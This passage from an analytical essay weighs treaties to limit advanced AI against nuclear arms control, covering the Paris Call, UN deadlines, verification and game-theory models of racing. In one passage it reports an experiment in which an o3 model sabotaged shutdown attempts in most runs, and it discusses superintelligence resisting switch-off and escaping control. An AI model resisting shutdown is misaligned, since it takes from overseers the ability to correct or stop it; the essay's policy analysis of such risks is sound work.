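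Chips are an obvious obstacle to an agreement between the United States and China, because the chip supply that could be used to enforce a joint limit on AI is currently one of the things they are fighting over. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) describes a November pact to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China.

### The Paris Call and the UN's deadline

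In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (9 November 2026), the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. They describe a consensus on the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" in areas including incident reporting and verification. They also cite September's call for control of frontier models, although Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported at the time that France had not signed it.

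*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the call and promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The text provides for outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it was too weak.

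The Paris Call is almost certainly not a treaty. The Dutch government published it as a "diplomatic statement" (*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, Government.nl, 2026), and Canada titled it *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). These labels don't settle its legal status, which depends on whether states intended to create legal obligations, but the text also has companies as signatories and no ratification procedure. A company that broke its promise would face embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit at home if it had misled customers or investors.

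In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody could verify would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). At the Barbados summit on 23 November, he asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

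As Secretary-General, Guterres could propose a deadline but not impose one, and he did not ask for a ban on superintelligence. The summit's own declaration, the Bridgetown Call, focused instead on urging governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI in developing countries, and participants proposed regional pools of computing power. Many of the countries whose votes a treaty would need at the UN therefore want more chips. The November draft could accommodate them because it would let members use supervised data centres, but that access would have to be a real part of the bargain.

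### Autonomous weapons

Negotiations on a binding AI treaty are most advanced for autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed these weapons for thirteen years, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 agreement under which countries later banned blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so Russia or the United States can hold up any text.

On 21 November 2026, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, but that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports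 that on 24 November Guterres repeated to the Security Council his call for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument.

Most governments agree with him that the problem needs attention. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. If the Geneva talks fail, supporters could write a treaty elsewhere by majority vote, as campaigners did for nuclear weapons, though probably without some of the countries building autonomous weapons.

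Even a strong weapons treaty would cover only part of the danger from AI. It could keep a person in charge of decisions to kill, and Guterres also wants AI kept out of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it would not stop a company from training a civilian model that nobody could control.

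## Where AI differs from nuclear weapons, and which lessons carry over

The draft AI treaties borrow most of their clauses from arms control, which makes sense only if the two problems are similar enough. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study the first years of the atomic age, when scientists knew a bomb was possible but nobody had built one. Others cover military strategy, international institutions or domestic safety rules.

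The researchers in the review mostly agree that nuclear technology and AI both came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. They also agree on several differences. AI is software, it changes much faster, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has created a consensus about its dangers. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful because it can warn people against policies that failed and make ambitious proposals easier to take seriously.

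That conclusion partly reflects how Hatz chose the works. The review includes only research that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history, so people who consider the exercise pointless were less likely to appear in it. Hatz also relays the researchers' warnings that nuclear weapons are a single case and that nobody can rerun the Cold War without the Non-Proliferation Treaty to see what difference it made.

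*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) admits that no comparison is perfect but relies on nuclear precedents partly because AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence. Those intuitions are a fair reason to use the nuclear analogy to explain a problem, but they are not evidence that AI will follow the same course. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that basing AI policy on the analogy is "conceptually flawed" because AI is a general-purpose technology and the comparison raises false hopes of controlling the spread of models.

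### The comparison point by point

| Question | Nuclear weapons | Superintelligence | Effect on a legal limit for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist yet? | Yes, before any law on it | No | Easier |
| Does any state's defence depend on it? | Nine states and 33 allies | Not yet | Easier for now |
| Does it endanger its maker? | Mainly through retaliation | Directly, if control fails | Easier, if governments believe it |
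| Can a treaty define it? | Yes, by its physics | Only through substitutes such as computation | Harder |
| Can others see a breach? | Often | Large data centres, but not always what they do | Harder, and worse with time |
| Who builds it? | Governments | Mostly companies | Mixed |
| What civilian value would a ban forgo? | Little | Potentially a great deal | Harder |
| How fast must the law act? | The ban took seven decades | Possibly within years | Harder |

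*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical arms control and judges AI less favourable on most of eight dimensions. But these are one author's qualitative judgements, and counting them tells us little. The danger AI poses to its own makers could outweigh every other factor if governments took it seriously.

### A weapon nobody has yet

No government has a superintelligence, so a ban would only stop the United States and China from acquiring one. They are in the position of the countries that joined the prohibition treaty easily, which had no nuclear weapons to give up.

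Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, dispute that this makes restraint easy, arguing that no country can remain a great power without its own cutting-edge AI. They point to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by April 2026. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that armed forces are spending billions of dollars on AI and adopting it quickly, though not for nuclear decisions.

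A ban on superintelligence could leave all of those systems in service. But superintelligence differs from them only in degree, and an army that relies on this year's model will want next year's. States do not yet depend on superintelligence, which is an advantage over the nuclear case, but probably a temporary one.

### What inspectors could see

A nuclear bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh. Superintelligence has no agreed definition, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Draft treaties therefore limit computation, which works as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of it. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) finds that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical assets that people can monitor. If dangerous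 AI became widely accessible, he thinks the rules for genetic engineering might be a better model.

Chips are also harder to police than uranium because they give off no radiation. Trained models are hard to secure too, since a thief can copy one while leaving the original in place.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, think these difficulties put AI in a "dead zone". Their essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. They argue that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy. AI meets neither condition, so inspectors would have to see so much that they would learn military and commercial secrets.

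Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the same theory and reach the opposite conclusion about superintelligence. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres, unlike most civilian AI, and no economy depends on superintelligence because it doesn't exist yet. They are right that a treaty could ignore most AI. But the companies closest to superintelligence train their largest models to sell them, so an inspector might find the dangerous project and the next commercial product in the same building. Katzke and Futerman also concede that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make control harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that it may be very difficult to design inspections that withstand cheating aided by highly capable AI.

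### A shrinking warning time

Even an agreement that every country obeys could become less stable over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop making their AI more capable but keep accumulating chips. If the follower secretly restarts on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. After a year of compliance it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because it would have more chips.

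A shorter warning time requires more intensive monitoring to deter cheating, and neither government will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive once the warning time falls below 6.9 months, which happens about 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months. The agreement is unworkable from the start if monitoring costs twice as much, or if the follower has as many chips as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months.

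Gan chose these costs and benefits for illustration, so month 19 is not a date to plan around. The more reliable result is that a fixed lead takes less time to close as computing power grows. A treaty that also slowed the growth in chips would give governments longer to respond.

In the model's example, a 32 percent chance of catching cheating in time can be enough to deter it, because a government that cheats risks losing the benefits of cooperation. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. That might be tolerable for a few extra missiles, but even one undetected superintelligence could be unacceptable.

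### Companies and the value of what they make

Governments built the bomb, and civilian reactors were separate enough from it that the Non-Proliferation Treaty could offer countries reactors in return for not building weapons. AI's harmless and harmful uses are not separate in this way. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can do a lawyer's paperwork, write scam emails and help a biologist design proteins.

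The income from AI affects a government's willingness to wait. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that earn returns each round from the AI they already have, until one of them develops artificial general intelligence, AI able to replace human thinking on most tasks. Cooperation is easier to sustain if careful development earns good returns in the meantime, and harder if fast development earns more. The paper cites a 2023 estimate that AI could bring in as much as $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year. That figure covers AI in general, so a narrow ban would forgo only part of it, but even a small part would give companies ample reason to lobby against the ban.

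One advantage of private ownership for a treaty is that a government can restrain a company without giving up its own weapons. The United States has already forced one AI model offline. Vaynman and Volpe propose going further by enlisting companies in an "AI cartel" with leading states. Members would use watermarks or special hardware to distinguish military AI from civilian AI, and companies would join to keep access to markets and government contracts. This might make military AI easier to control, but it would do little about a civilian model that escaped its developer.

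### Seven decades or a few years

The nuclear ban came 72 years after Hiroshima, although governments had started quickly. The Financial Times' *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* notes that the United States proposed UN control of nuclear resources in 1946, less than a year after the bombings. According to the research Hatz reviewed, the shock of the bomb briefly made radical ideas respectable, but secrecy, domestic politics and the early Cold War ended that opportunity.

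With AI, there may be no chance for a second attempt decades later. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the RAND collection, forecast in 2025 that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Gan examines a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause development in 2035 and restart in 2040. That pause is more than three times as long as Gan's main example could support.

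Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, doubts that slower is safer. She fears a long period in which governments misjudge how advanced their rivals are, and argues that a faster, more open race might be more stable. This is a reasonable worry about war between countries, but her argument for a faster race is weaker if the main danger is that nobody can control the AI system it produces.

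### Why a ban could serve every state

Des Browne, the former British defence secretary, calls a nuclear weapon "an instrument rather than an agent" in his RUSI commentary. Such a weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off, and he expects superintelligence to do all three. Nuclear deterrence can protect the country that practises it while putting everyone else at risk, but an uncontrollable AI would not protect even its maker. Miotti therefore argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

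*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes this argument furthest. Its answer is "Not if they understand the threat." North Korea defied the world to build nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders do not want to die. On this view, they would have the same reason not to build superintelligence and to help stop anyone else from building it.

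In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, describes the race to build nuclear weapons this way but argues that AI is different if the chance of catastrophe is high enough.

Suppose one country has stopped developing superintelligence and its rival is deciding whether to build it. Let *p* be the probability that the system escapes control, *W* the value of winning and *D* the size of the loss in a catastrophe. If stopping is worth zero, building is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is negative when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If the loss is nine times the value of winning, building is worse than stopping once the risk passes 10 percent. The threshold falls to 1 percent if the loss is 99 times as large as the value of winning.

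Above that threshold, each country prefers to stop as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will settle for rabbits if they doubt their partners. The countries still need to reassure each other, but neither gains by cheating if the other complies. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations showed that this was extremely unlikely, and the test went ahead. If they had shown a large risk, even wartime enemies would have shared an interest in not building the bomb.

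Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model, and Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding existential risks to the race could create conditions for cooperation. In the RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive advanced AI, because no country could test a disarming first strike or a perfect defence in advance. If he is right, a nuclear power could lose the AI race without being open to conquest, so it would have less reason to gamble on winning.

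### Why the race could return

The same formula also favors building for a government that thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good but puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent. That government would see an AI ban much as the nuclear powers saw the ban on nuclear weapons, as a demand to give up an advantage without knowing whether rivals would do the same. Even *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* concedes that a reckless state might go ahead if it believed it had a 95 percent chance of great power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. The page responds that the evidence doesn't support those odds, and that other countries could monitor such a state and, if necessary, use force.

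Even leaders who believe superintelligence is dangerous may build it. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If these leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they would build, because a 10 percent chance of disaster is better than a 20 percent chance. Katzke and Futerman believe verification could prevent this by making each side confident that the other had stopped.

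Roussel and colleagues calculate when rivals must trust each other before they will stop racing to build superintelligence. They measure the harm from losing control as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely, and assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Suppose two rivals are equally capable, are fairly sure what superintelligence requires, and believe the winner will take everything. By the paper's formulas, both will race if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the benefit. If the harm is more than about 8.9 times the benefit, each will stop even if the other continues. Between those values, each will stop only if it trusts the other to stop too.

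In this model, a country that pauses can still win by building superintelligence safely later. A permanent ban would remove that prospect, so the model supports a temporary halt more strongly than a permanent one.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, citing open letters, polls, the Bletchley summit and the new AI safety institutes, but most of their political evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. Dodge and Hochberg quote Vice President J.D. Vance telling the Paris AI summit in February 2025, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." A leader's incentives may also differ from the country's. One reader of the online essay pointed out that a ruler might gamble on superintelligence, hoping to live almost forever.

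Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control altogether. They see AI as a source of national power, more like heavy industry than a class of weapon, and think a hostile government's compliance would be almost impossible to verify. They argue that the United States would obey a treaty because its courts enforce the law, while China would cheat, as Germany did after Versailles and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War. China also lags in advanced models and chips, so it would gain if everyone slowed down. They want the United States to deny its adversaries the technology and move ahead "as quickly as possible".

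The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that their fear of cheating is reasonable, although inspected limits on nuclear missiles worked for years. Their answer to the shared danger is much weaker. They describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers told it to allow the shutdown. They say such systems are developing "a mind of their own", and take this as a reason to keep advanced AI away from other countries. But an American system that resisted its operators would endanger Americans first, and winning the race would not protect them.

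The two sides disagree mainly about how likely people are to lose control of AI. In the nuclear debate, governments could agree on what the weapons did to a city and still want different laws, because only some of them relied on the weapons. With AI, governments might want the same law if they agreed on the facts. Research on whether people can control advanced AI therefore matters more politically than the humanitarian evidence did in the nuclear debate.

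### Which nuclear lessons still apply

The Court's caution in 1996 applies directly to AI. Enormous danger alone does not make a technology illegal, and a ban will not bind the main developers if they reject it. The one qualification is that some smaller countries have leverage over the chip supply.

The failure of the 1946 American plan for UN control of atomic energy is also relevant to AI. One study in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. China could likewise see a freeze on AI as an attempt to keep it behind, while Dodge and Hochberg fear that a treaty would help China catch up. Any AI agreement would have to overcome both suspicions.

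The humanitarian campaign's disappointing results are less discouraging for AI than they seem, because its conferences mostly presented nuclear-armed governments with evidence of what their weapons would do to other people. Evidence that developers cannot control their own AI systems would show a government that its project might harm its own country, which is harder to dismiss.

The lesson of patience carries over less well to AI. Nuclear inspections and test-ban monitoring improved over decades, but an AI agreement that began with weak monitoring might not have time to improve it, because growing computing power would keep shortening the warning time.

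Other lessons are reversed for AI. Supporters of the nuclear ban could outlaw the weapons first and wait for the countries that own them to join, because a country can dismantle warheads decades after building them. But a country that had lost control of a superintelligence could not join late and dismantle it. The leading developers therefore need to accept limits before they build one, even if most other countries join afterwards.

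The Non-Proliferation Treaty's compromise of recognising five nuclear powers is a poor model for AI. Limiting the number of owners reduces the chance that someone will misuse a dangerous technology, but if nobody can control the system, one authorised owner could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

National survival could also become an argument for a ban. Nuclear powers invoked it to keep their weapons, but a government convinced that it could not control superintelligence would have to invoke it in favour of prohibition. A government that doubted the danger would still invoke it against a ban.
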